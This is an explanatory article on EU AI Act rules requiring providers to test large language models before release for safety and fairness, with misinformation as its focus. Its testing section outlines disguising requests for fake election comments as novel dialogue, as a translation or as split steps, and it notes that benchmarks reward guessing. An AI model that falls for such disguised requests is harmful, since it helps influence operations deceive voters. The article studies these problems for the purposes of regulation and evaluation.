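# Safety and fairness testing of large AI models before release as a response to generated misinformation

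## Large language models, false text and tests before release

A large language model is a computer system that learns from very large amounts of text and writes replies to prompts, which are questions or instructions from a user. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to draft letters, write software and look things up, but the same models can also produce misinformation cheaply and in many languages. Misinformation is false or misleading content, and it is called disinformation when someone spreads it in order to deceive. One proposed response, drawn from the law on risky products such as machinery and medical devices, would require developers to test their models for safety and fairness before the public can use them. The European Union included a version of this requirement in its AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024.

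### How a model writes, and why it can be wrong

A language model writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word or fragment that could come next, adds one of the likelier candidates to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model practises predicting the next word across huge collections of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the sentences in those collections are not labelled true or false. The training rewards plausible continuations. When the model has no basis for a correct answer, the likeliest continuation is "still a fluent and confident-looking answer", according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

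A language model learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns, which strangers' birthdays do not. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that this difference produces errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof relies on the fact that anyone can use a model to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, by checking whether it gives each statement a high enough probability. The model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in this sorting, and birthdays have no pattern to sort by. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear repeatedly, but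 the opening hours of a village polling station are more like a birthday.

Later stages of training remove many of these errors, and a chatbot can also search the web. Some errors survive partly because most of the standard tests for comparing models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time, and almost never declined to answer. Its newer model gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and wrong 26% of the time, because it declined more than half the questions. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first. This matters for drafting a legal duty to test, because developers tune their models to the tests that count, and a badly chosen test can reward the wrong behaviour.

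An answer's tone does little to help readers judge whether it is correct. In the experiments in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt.

### Model error and misuse

If a voter in Leipzig asks a chatbot when the election is and it gives a date one week too late, this is a model error, because the voter wanted a true answer. Before the American midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. The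 German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported that 20% of all answers contained major factual errors.

A hypothetical operator who wants fewer people to vote could ask a model for 10,000 short comments in German and Slovak, all claiming that polling day has moved, but written in the voices of different people, such as a worried grandmother, a commuter in a hurry or a student. Without a language model, the operator would need writers in both languages or would have to paste the same few sentences thousands of times, which is easy to spot. With one, a short script can send the request in batches and collect the results. This is misuse, the deliberate use of a model to produce deceptive text. If the operator then posts the comments through fake accounts, the scheme is an influence operation, which is an organised, concealed effort to change what a public believes or does.

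The operator in this example is invented, but real groups have used the same method. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), people linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted as if from different parts of the world. OpenAI's *Operation “Helgoland Bite”* (2025) describes how another group, apparently in Russia, used the company's models a year earlier for German-language posts about the 2025 German election.

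The Leipzig voter and the people who read the operator's comments may end up believing the same false sentence, but the remedies differ. A more accurate model would help the voter but would not hinder the operator, who supplies the falsehood and needs the model only for good prose. A model that writes better Slovak would help the operator more. A model that refuses every request for fake comments can still give the voter the wrong date. *Recital 110*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, lists misuse, model reliability and model fairness as separate influences on systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

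### The product-safety idea

The basic rule of European law on consumer goods is that businesses may put only safe products on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) explain the duties of manufacturers and national authorities. Before sale, the manufacturer assesses the product's risks, designs it to deal with them and documents the work. National authorities check products that are already on the market, and member states can fine businesses that broke the rules. "Placing on the market", which separates the two stages, means making a product available in the EU for the first time.

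In established industries, risk assessment is fairly mechanical. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) describe the usual method in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*. Assessors list the ways using or misusing the product could hurt someone, rate each for severity (from passing discomfort to death) and likelihood, and use the ratings to identify which risks need to be reduced. The maker removes the hazard from the design where possible, for example by rounding the edges of a surgical instrument, then adds guards, then warns the user. Some rules are much more detailed. For medical tests that diagnose HIV, the European Commission has specified how many experiments the maker must run, whether experts or laypeople should carry them out, and what scores the test must reach.

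Much depends on testing before sale, because checks afterwards are limited. In *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Ashton (2026) reports that market authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, and that the Commission considers this surveillance insufficient.

Language models less obviously belong in this scheme. The European Commission counts chatbots as products under the general rules, but those rules define "safe" in terms of consumers' health and safety, including mental health. Someone who stays at home on polling day because of a false comment loses a vote but suffers no harm to their health. The AI Act keeps the method of product law and widens the list of harms to include those to fundamental rights and democracy. Pouget and Zuhdi doubt that the method can cover these harms. Industry has no agreed scale for the severity of rights violations,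 and engineers cannot take a trained model apart and check each component as they would with an engine, so they must rely almost entirely on testing its behaviour.

A product's intended purpose also matters in product law. The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and go into many different products. Large language models are the main example. Such a model has no single intended purpose, so its provider (the company or body that develops it and puts it on the market) has to test for uses that the provider did not choose and may not foresee.

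Unlike testing before release, liability law provides compensation after harm has occurred. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) recently renewed the EU's rules, treating software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, though courts can lighten the burden in difficult cases. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) lists the harms covered as death and injury, damage to property and loss of private data. The list does not include a lost vote, and the Directive does not count information as a product.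 Even if the list were longer, liability would be poorly suited to misinformation, which tends to do a little harm to a great many people, few of whom could trace it to a particular model.

Rules on publication apply to the speaker rather than the tool. Section 108a of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to deceive people into not voting, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine (Bundeswahlleiterin, *German Criminal Code (StGB)*, 2019). Failed attempts are also punishable. The law covers the operator whether a model or paid staff wrote the comments. But prosecutors must first find the operator, who may be in a country that will not extradite anyone. The law also does not help the Leipzig voter, because nobody intended to deceive.

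A duty to test large models before release applies without anyone having to identify a victim or a culprit. That is most of its appeal, but it also makes the duty depend heavily on the tests.

### What a safety test and a fairness test ask

A safety test asks whether a model can or will produce harmful output, including when someone deliberately pushes it to. A sample item might read: "Write 20 comments in Slovak, each in a different voice, telling readers that Sunday's election will take place a week later." Testers run the item many times, because a model's reply varies from run to run, and count how often they get usable comments. They then disguise the request by presenting it as dialogue for a novel, pasting in a German comment and asking only for a translation, or breaking the job into harmless-looking steps. If the model produces usable comments in 3 of 100 plain attempts and 40 of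 100 disguised ones (invented figures), someone has to decide whether those rates are low enough.

If the election really had moved, a town hall might need very similar sentences, so the words alone do not settle whether the item's request is misuse. That depends on facts outside the model and on what the person asking does next.

A fairness test compares a model's errors, refusals or slant across groups, languages or political views to see whether they fall unequally. For example, testers can ask the model "When is the next election, and what do I need to bring?" in German about Germany and in Slovak about Slovakia, run each version several hundred times and compare the shares of wrong answers. If 4% of the German answers and 11% of the Slovak ones are wrong (again, invented figures), the gap is seven percentage points. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a large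 scale in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asking six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day reporting by six regional services of BBC News. Testers can use the same design for refusals by sending the operator's request in both languages and checking whether the model turns it down less often in Slovak.

A model can pass the fairness test and still give false answers, for example if it gives wrong dates equally often in both languages. There is also no natural cut-off for failing, so one would have to be chosen for election questions. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could treat a consistent 20% disparity between groups as a reason to investigate software that scores employees, and use a much lower figure for access to medical care.

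### Where law can act

The operator's comments pass through three stages on their way to a reader, and law can act at each of them.

A testing requirement can bind the provider before release. If the provider runs tests like those above and finds that the model writes the comments on request, it can train the model to decline or add a filter. The protection applies to everyone who uses that model, but the operator can switch to another one or take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

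Once a model is in use, the law can bind the people who work with it. These include deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system in their professional work, and the operator, to whom criminal law can apply directly. A provider that runs its model as an online service can also detect patterns that no test item contains, such as one account requesting thousands of comments about the same election, and can close the account. If the operator runs the model on their own computer, the provider cannot monitor its use in this way.

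Generated comments mislead people only once they are distributed, and at that stage the law can bind publishers and the online platforms that carry the comments. In the cases that OpenAI examined, some generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and the company attributed the difference mainly to factors such as the popularity of the accounts that posted them. A platform can look for accounts that act together without determining who or what wrote the text. Machine-readable marking, a hidden signal that lets software recognise content as AI-made, spans the stages because the provider has to build it in early but it becomes useful only once the text is in circulation.

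A chatbot's wrong answer goes directly to the voter in Leipzig, without passing through a platform that could catch it during distribution. Model errors therefore have to be addressed before release or within the service itself.

People disagree about whether a legal duty to test large language models for safety and fairness before release would reduce misinformation, and whether any reduction would come from fewer model errors, less misuse or both. They mostly differ on how much harm generated text adds to that of falsehoods already in circulation, whether a test can measure misuse at all, whether fairness tests are relevant, and whether a duty on providers ever reaches someone like the operator.

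## How European drafts treated text generators, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. As Arda explains in *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), two other bodies then had to agree on the text: the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers represent the member states' governments. Each wrote its own version, and negotiators settled on a joint one in December 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than halfway through this process. The first drafters had been thinking of software that does one job, such as recognising faces or ranking job applicants, so later drafters had to decide who should test a product that writes almost anything.

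### The Commission's proposal: duties by intended use

The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by the purpose their provider intended, and listed the "high-risk" purposes in Annex III. Examples included biometric identification and the management of critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2023). According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the requirements for high-risk systems cover documentation, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and aim to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

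Testing was part of the conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets those requirements. The provider had to complete it before placing the system on the market. The Commission's text, which the European Parliament (2023) printed beside its own amendments, would have most providers assess their own systems. The Commission reasoned that professional certifiers knew ordinary product safety better than the risks of AI. It wanted an outside body only for AI in products that already had certifiers and for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces.

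A company would therefore have had to test a language model it sold for ranking job applicants, but could have released the same model as a general chatbot without any testing. Fortune pointed out that the proposal did not deal with general-purpose AI and mentioned chatbots only in connection with "minimum transparency obligations".

Two of the transparency rules came close to addressing misinformation. Providers had to make sure that people knew when they were dealing with an AI system, unless it was obvious. Deployers of deepfake tools, whom the early drafts called "users", had to disclose that their content was artificial. Fernandez notes that the Commission considered deepfakes a limited risk, which is why it required disclosure and not tests. The deepfake rule applied to "image, audio or video content" that resembled real people, places or events. It left out text, which the 2023 American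 executive order on AI included in its definition of synthetic content, as the Mozilla Foundation observes. The Commission's rule would have required a label on a fake recording of a Slovak mayor announcing a new polling day, but not on ten thousand written comments making the same announcement.

The Commission also proposed banning systems that manipulate people through "subliminal techniques beyond their consciousness". This ban would not have helped either, because people read comments consciously.

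### The Council's text on general-purpose AI

Governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT made it widely known. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* describes a draft from France, which then chaired the Council's meetings. The other governments discussed it in May 2022. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved a final version on 18 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later, and ministers adopted the text on 6 December, as the Council of the EU announced in *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

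The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defined a general-purpose AI system as one that the provider intends for "generally applicable functions", such as question answering and translation. Article 4b applied to any such system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose or build into a high-risk product. The system's provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements only after the Commission adopted an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation that would adapt them to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act's entry into force to adopt it. The governments wanted a consultation and a detailed impact assessment first, and they chose this procedure because it gave them "the final say" on how the requirements would apply.

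From then on, the provider would have assessed its own system for the dangers of high-risk uses before placing it on the market. The ordinary rules referred to a system's intended purpose, but the provider of a general-purpose system would have had to consider its possible high-risk uses instead. For a chatbot, this might have meant checking how it ranks job applicants. Annex III did not list writing news or comments as a high-risk use, so a provider could have met every requirement without testing whether its model would write fake comments.

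Article 4c exempted a provider from even these duties if it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in its instructions, acted in good faith, and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that later detected or heard about misuse had to take proportionate measures to stop it. This requirement was the only part of the Council's rules on general-purpose AI that dealt directly with misuse, and it applied after release.

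Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, thought the opt-out could leave providers with almost no incentive to consider safety from the outset. They also saw a problem with both readings of Article 4b. If the duties began only when somebody used a model in a high-risk area, they came too late, because any bias or other flaw would already have spread to many applications. If the duties applied to any model that could be used in such an area, they covered every model, including many that posed little danger. Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested a separate "general-risk" category with its own obligations. They also wanted providers of very large models to monitor systemic risks regularly, as the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required of the largest platforms.

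Business groups had the opposite complaint. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' associations, argued that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's principle of regulating by risk. It predicted that Europe would lose access to systems that use such AI in high-risk areas and called for an impact assessment.

### The plan to list text generators as high-risk

Parliament's lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Agence Europe reported that their first draft report, in 2022, added systems to the high-risk list, including some that political parties use. On 6 February 2023 they circulated a new version of Annex III, which, according to PYMNTS, contained a category for AI-generated text that people could mistake for human writing.

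The wording probably came from two older amendments, 3237 and 3238, which Tiulkanov (2023) identified in *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*. Tudorache and colleagues signed the first, and Benifei and colleagues signed the second. Both covered AI systems intended to use limited human input to produce complex text, such as news articles, opinion pieces, novels, scripts and scientific articles, that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". The first exempted systems used only for content that a human reviews and for which someone established in the EU is liable or holds editorial responsibility, while the second exempted content that is plainly artistic or fictional.

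This draft would have imposed a heavier testing duty on text generators than any of the others. Providers of listed systems would have had to complete the full conformity assessment before release, and the duty would have applied without an implementing act. But the definition depended on whether readers were wrong about who had written the text. It could cover an accurate article that readers took for a journalist's work, but not a wrong polling date that a chatbot gave to a voter who knew the answer came from a machine. Helberger and Diakopoulos objected that authenticity was not necessarily the main problem, and named factual mistakes, unverifiable answers and the easy amplification of disinformation among the risks that the proposal overlooked.

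It was unclear whether the proposal covered ChatGPT. Tiulkanov argued that it did not, because ChatGPT shows its output to the person who asked for it, who knows where it came from and decides whether to use it. This reading is reasonable when a person sits between the model and the public, but less so for an influence campaign, whose script can send the model's comments to fake accounts without anyone reading them first. The exception for human review might not have helped ChatGPT much, since it applied only to systems used exclusively for reviewed content, and the provider of a general chatbot cannot promise that people will review all of its output.

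Opponents focused on the regulatory burden. The Center for Data Innovation's *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage* (2023) called the addition sloppy and the risk of such tools low, and accused the EU of "hitting the panic button". That charge does not fit the dates well, because members of Parliament had filed the two amendments in June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had also objected to the wording in a white paper for European officials. Tiulkanov's concern was more technical. The Commission would be able to add new uses to Annex III only within eight defined areas, but the amendments created a ninth, "Other applications", which would have let it add almost anything without going back to Parliament and the Council.

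The negotiators debated the Act at length on 15 February without reaching an overall agreement, Bertuzzi reported. In March one of them said that lawmakers would write provisions for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT (Wallace, 2023, *AI Act's definition of 'high risk' is final obstacle to a deal*). On 17 April, ThePrint reported that Benifei and Tudorache had proposed making companies with generative AI disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. On 26 April, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the two had deleted the entry in Annex III. The political groups reached a deal on 27 April that included stricter rules for "foundation models", the large models on which other products run, according to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

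Table.Media gave no reason for the deletion, but the order of events suggests that the negotiators replaced the entry with rules for foundation models that they thought fitted better. Annex III is a list of purposes, and a general chatbot has no single purpose. The recitals that Parliament adopted in June support this explanation, stating that the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". Lobbying may have contributed, though the new rules did little to help the industry, since they covered every foundation model, whether or not its text could pass for a person's.

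### Article 28b: tests for every foundation model

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 28b set out the duties for foundation models. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes the definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Large language models easily fit this definition.

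Paragraph 1 required a provider to comply before making the model available on the market or putting it into service. This applied whether the provider sold the model alone, built it into a product, ran it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. The rule had no size threshold, so a small open-weight model that fitted the definition needed the same kinds of tests as the model behind ChatGPT.

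Paragraph 2(a) contained the main testing duty. Providers had to "demonstrate through appropriate design, testing and analysis" that they had identified and reduced the risks they could reasonably foresee, whether to democracy and the rule of law, to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, or to the environment. They had to do this before and throughout development, and to document any risks they could not remove.

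The clause's mention of democracy made it relevant to misinformation such as false polling dates. After 2023, a provider could hardly have claimed that fake election comments were unforeseeable. The clause covered both model error and misuse because it addressed risks regardless of who caused them.

The clause was much vaguer about what would satisfy it. Parliament set no failure rate above which a provider had to hold a model back, and a provider that documented the remaining risks could still release the model. The clause mentioned the use of independent experts only as an example of a suitable method. According to a recital, this was because expertise in assessing such models was lacking and methods for outside audits were "still under development". Providers would therefore mostly have assessed their own models, as under the Commission's proposal, though against a longer list of harms.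 Parliament expected technical standards and benchmarks to supply the detail later.

Paragraph 2(b) limited providers to training datasets whose sources they had examined for suitability and possible bias. This was the closest Article 28b came to a fairness test, but it applied only to the training data. A provider could comply without ever comparing the model's wrong answers in German and Slovak. Poor training data might explain a gap between the two languages, but a provider would have to test the finished model to find that gap.

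Paragraph 2(c) of Parliament's draft required models to have appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand why a model produces an output), corrigibility (how readily they can correct it), safety and cybersecurity. Providers had to assess these through methods such as model evaluation with independent experts, and through "extensive testing" during design and development. A regulator could have read "performance" to include the accuracy of answers about elections, but Parliament did not specify this, and a provider could equally have reported its model's scores in mathematics.

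The remaining points of paragraph 2 were mostly administrative:

- (d) reduce the use of energy and resources, once standards existed;
- (e) write technical documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model;
- (f) set up a quality management system;
- (g) register the model in an EU database.

Paragraph 3 required providers to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. An authority that suspected a problem could at least have read the provider's account of its model.

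Paragraph 4 added three duties for providers of models used in generative AI, which Parliament described as systems specifically intended to generate content such as "complex text, images, audio, or video". Providers had to comply with the rule on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and to publish a summary of the copyrighted training data they had used. The only duty aimed at the content of the output was to train and design the model with "adequate safeguards against the generation of content in breach of Union law", without prejudice to freedom of expression.

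That clause covered little misinformation, because most misinformation is lawful. Someone who writes that crime in Leipzig has doubled, when it has fallen, usually breaks no law. Nor does someone who posts the claim a hundred times while posing as a worried grandmother, though a platform may remove the posts for breaking its own rules. Parliament also referred only to Union law, and the German ban on deceiving people into not voting is national law. On a literal reading, then, the safeguards did not have to stop the operator's false polling date, even though it was one of the few kinds of false statement that a criminal court could punish.

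The limit made sense because a duty to prevent lawful but false statements would have required providers to decide what is true for all their users, including novelists and satirists. But it left misinformation to paragraph 2(a), which required providers to reduce risks to democracy by whatever methods they could defend as appropriate.

Parliament also extended the deepfake rule to text, but only text that shows people "appearing to say or do things they did not say or do". The rule would have required a label on an invented quotation from a real candidate, but not obviously on a comment by an invented grandmother, since that misrepresents no real person. Bird & Bird's *AI Act moves to plenary vote in European Parliament* explains that Parliament also put the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, which choose the posts people see, on the high-risk list. Parliament was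 therefore prepared to require an assessment of the software that spreads a false comment as well as tests of the model that writes it.

### The three governments' paper and the December compromise

Parliament and the Council now had to reconcile a duty to test every foundation model with one that depended on a future implementing act and an opt-out. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy widened the gap with a joint paper. They argued that the risks of AI come from its uses rather than the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications. For foundation models they preferred codes of conduct, which they described as mandatory self-regulation, to untested legal rules. Developers would publish "model cards", documents describing a model's abilities and limits. Penalties would not apply at first, but the governments left room for them if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

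France and Germany each had a young company building large models, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and all three governments worried about European firms falling behind. Their argument went beyond industrial policy. Parliament itself had acknowledged that methods for auditing these models were immature, and there is a case against writing duties into law before anyone knows how to check them. But a code of conduct would have let developers choose the tests. Article 28b would have required providers to consider risks to democracy, whereas a code would have covered fake election comments only if its drafters had thought to include them. A regulator could not initially have punished a developer that ignored the code.

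The dispute came to dominate the negotiations. Project DISCO's *AI Act Negotiators Shouldn’t Forget Critical Provisions, As Foundation Models Overshadow Debate*, a technology industry commentary, complained that little time remained for the proposed bans before the decisive meeting on 6 December. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators were still at work two days into that meeting, after 32 hours of talks. They reached a political agreement that month (Madiega, 2024, *Artificial intelligence act*).

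Under the compromise, all providers of general-purpose AI would have to meet basic transparency requirements, according to an EU document that Fortune (2023) described. They needed an acceptable-use policy, up-to-date information about how they had trained their models, a detailed summary of the training data and a copyright policy. Free and open-source models were exempt. These requirements did not include testing whether a model wrote misinformation. The duty to test for risks and reduce them applied only to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, and the final Act kept this division.

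Parliament kept a binding duty to test, but the three governments got it limited to a handful of models, whose providers could use codes to show compliance. The duty covered generated text, as one of the models' outputs, wherever it could contribute to a systemic risk. Providers below the systemic-risk threshold no longer had to look for risks to democracy, which Article 28b would have required. Arda considers this threshold too high and criticises the exceptions for open-source models. Both criticisms matter for the operator's purposes, because generating short, plausible comments does not require the most capable model on the market.

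The final Act did extend disclosure to AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest (European Commission, 2026). Its exception for text under human review or editorial control, for which someone holds editorial responsibility, closely resembles the one that Tudorache's group had proposed for its high-risk category. That proposal would have required providers of systems outside the exception to assess them before release, whereas the Act requires publishers outside its exception to add a disclosure.

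## What the AI Act requires before a model reaches the market

Two articles of the final Act set out the duty to test that survived the negotiations. Article 51 determines which general-purpose models have systemic risk, and Article 55 lists what their providers must do. The recitals and the Code of Practice cover misinformation and fairness, which neither article mentions. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply. Much of what a provider must do about generated text therefore depends on the Code, which independent experts drafted and Parliament did not vote on.

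### Which models the duty covers

Article 51 applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure this directly, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter (a number that the model adjusts as it learns) for each word fragment in the training text. On that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and a model below the threshold is covered only if the Commission adds it.

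The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that applies to these models, with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting. The experts assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. They warned that the threshold might soon no longer identify only the most advanced models, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They urged the Commission to act.

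Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The article does not specify when the tests must take place, but the European Commission's *Recital 114* page states that providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The recital does not specify whether the provider's own staff or outsiders should do the testing.

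Recital 110 contains the Act's clearest link between these duties and misinformation. Its possible systemic risks, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" and negative effects on democratic processes. The recital also lists harmful bias and the facilitation of disinformation among the dangers that international work has identified. But recitals only guide how a law is interpreted, so a regulator would have to show a breach of Article 55 itself to fine a provider for ignoring false content.

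### The Code's steps before release

A provider does not have to sign the Code. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it can comply another way, but must then work out for itself what will satisfy the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. A provider that signs commits to a fixed sequence of work.

The company first writes a framework, a document describing how it will assess risks, who is responsible and what level of risk it will accept. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk condition, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The company runs lighter tests, many of them automated, throughout development, and must complete at least one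 full assessment before release.

The provider begins the full assessment by listing risks that could stem from the model, working out which are systemic, and adding four that the Code makes compulsory for every model. It then writes scenarios for each one. A scenario for manipulation might be the operator's batch of fake comments about polling day.

Next the provider analyses each risk. It collects information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts, and it tests the model. Tests can range from sets of questions to "uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model. The testers have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the misuse actors in the scenario. If the operator would disguise a request as dialogue for a novel, testing only the plain request is not enough. Where appropriate,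 testers should also have access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards, so that they can measure what it is able to do as well as what it does with its safeguards in place. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It may give a probability and a sum in euros, or just a word such as "moderate".

Testers need adequate time for this. The Code gives at least 20 business days, about four weeks, as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, but this is not a fixed minimum. A provider could defend a shorter period for a familiar test, but it would have to explain why that was enough.

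Outside evaluators must also test the model, which goes further than Recital 114. They must not be controlled by the provider or depend on it financially, operationally or for management, and they must know the risk in question and have experience testing models. Under one of two exceptions, a provider may go without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter for manipulation, since people who understand influence operations often work in a different profession from those who can run model evaluations. The AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to expect of evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators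 of General-Purpose AI models*.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the provider must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. The earlier model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A provider may therefore compare a new model's manipulation risk with that of an old model that nobody assessed under the Code. An old model is not necessarily a safe standard for generated comments, since people apparently in Russia were already using OpenAI's models for German election posts before July 2025.

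After testing, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must already have defined tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For manipulation, a hypothetical first tier might be comments that readers cannot tell from human ones, and the second a chatbot that shifts voting intentions more than a trained canvasser does. The provider chooses and justifies the tiers itself, whereas European rules set the scores that HIV tests must reach. The provider also adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something.

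If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must hold the model back, restrict it or take other steps, and add safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or open access in stages. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attack, including further training meant to remove them. The provider then identifies and analyses the risk again, and releases the model only once it decides the risk is acceptable.

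Finally, the provider reports to the AI Office. The report must justify the decision to release, describe the tests and their results, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official could read a few of the fake comments that the model wrote, or its refusals. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the provider may take up to 15 business days longer if it immediately submits a shorter interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The AI Office may then see the full test results three weeks after the public starts using the model. The provider doesn't need approval to release the model. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

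This is a real duty to test, and it is much more detailed than Parliament's Article 28b was. It sets detailed rules for procedure but hardly any for outcomes.

### Where misinformation and fairness stand

The Code deals with the two subjects at three levels, and a provider's duty is different at each.

| Place in the Code | Misinformation | Fairness | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
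| Four specified systemic risks | Harmful manipulation | Exploitation based on protected characteristics, as a possible result of manipulation | Always assess |
| Examples of other risks | False content; risks to democratic processes | Risks to non-discrimination | Consider when listing risks, and assess if systemic |
| Sources of risk | A tendency to "hallucinate" or to produce misinformation | Discriminatory bias | Take into account when working out which risks are systemic |

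The other three compulsory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale cyberattacks. Since harmful manipulation is on the same list, a provider cannot leave it out, even if it thinks the danger is small.

The Code's definition covers models that help someone use persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to bring about a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", either across a large population or among people who take high-stakes decisions. The operator's comments fit this well because they deceive, are aimed at an electorate, and can't be recognised by readers as machine-written. But the description concentrates on models that "significantly" enhance such abilities, particularly over several turns of conversation. Two-sentence comments need no conversation, and older models write them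 adequately. A provider could record the scenario, find that its new model adds little to what the operator could already do, and call the risk acceptable. Whether that would be fair or evasive depends on evidence about what generated text adds.

The Leipzig voter's wrong date can enter the assessment only as false content, not as manipulation, because nobody was trying to distort anything. A provider must consider false content but may not have to go on to assess it. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. Errors from a chatbot with millions of users can plainly spread at scale. The first condition is harder to meet. Weak models also get polling dates wrong, often more frequently, so a provider can reasonably argue that such errors are not specific to the most advanced models. However, Recital 110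 expressly mentions false content and links systemic risk to reliability and reach. The chairs' statement favours the narrower reading and asks the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

Fairness testing faces the same difficulty and has less support in the Code. A model that gives wrong election dates more often in Slovak than in German is biased, and providers must consider bias as a possible source of systemic risk when they identify which risks are systemic. But the Code does not require a provider to compare error rates in the two languages unless it finds that discrimination is itself a systemic risk of the model.

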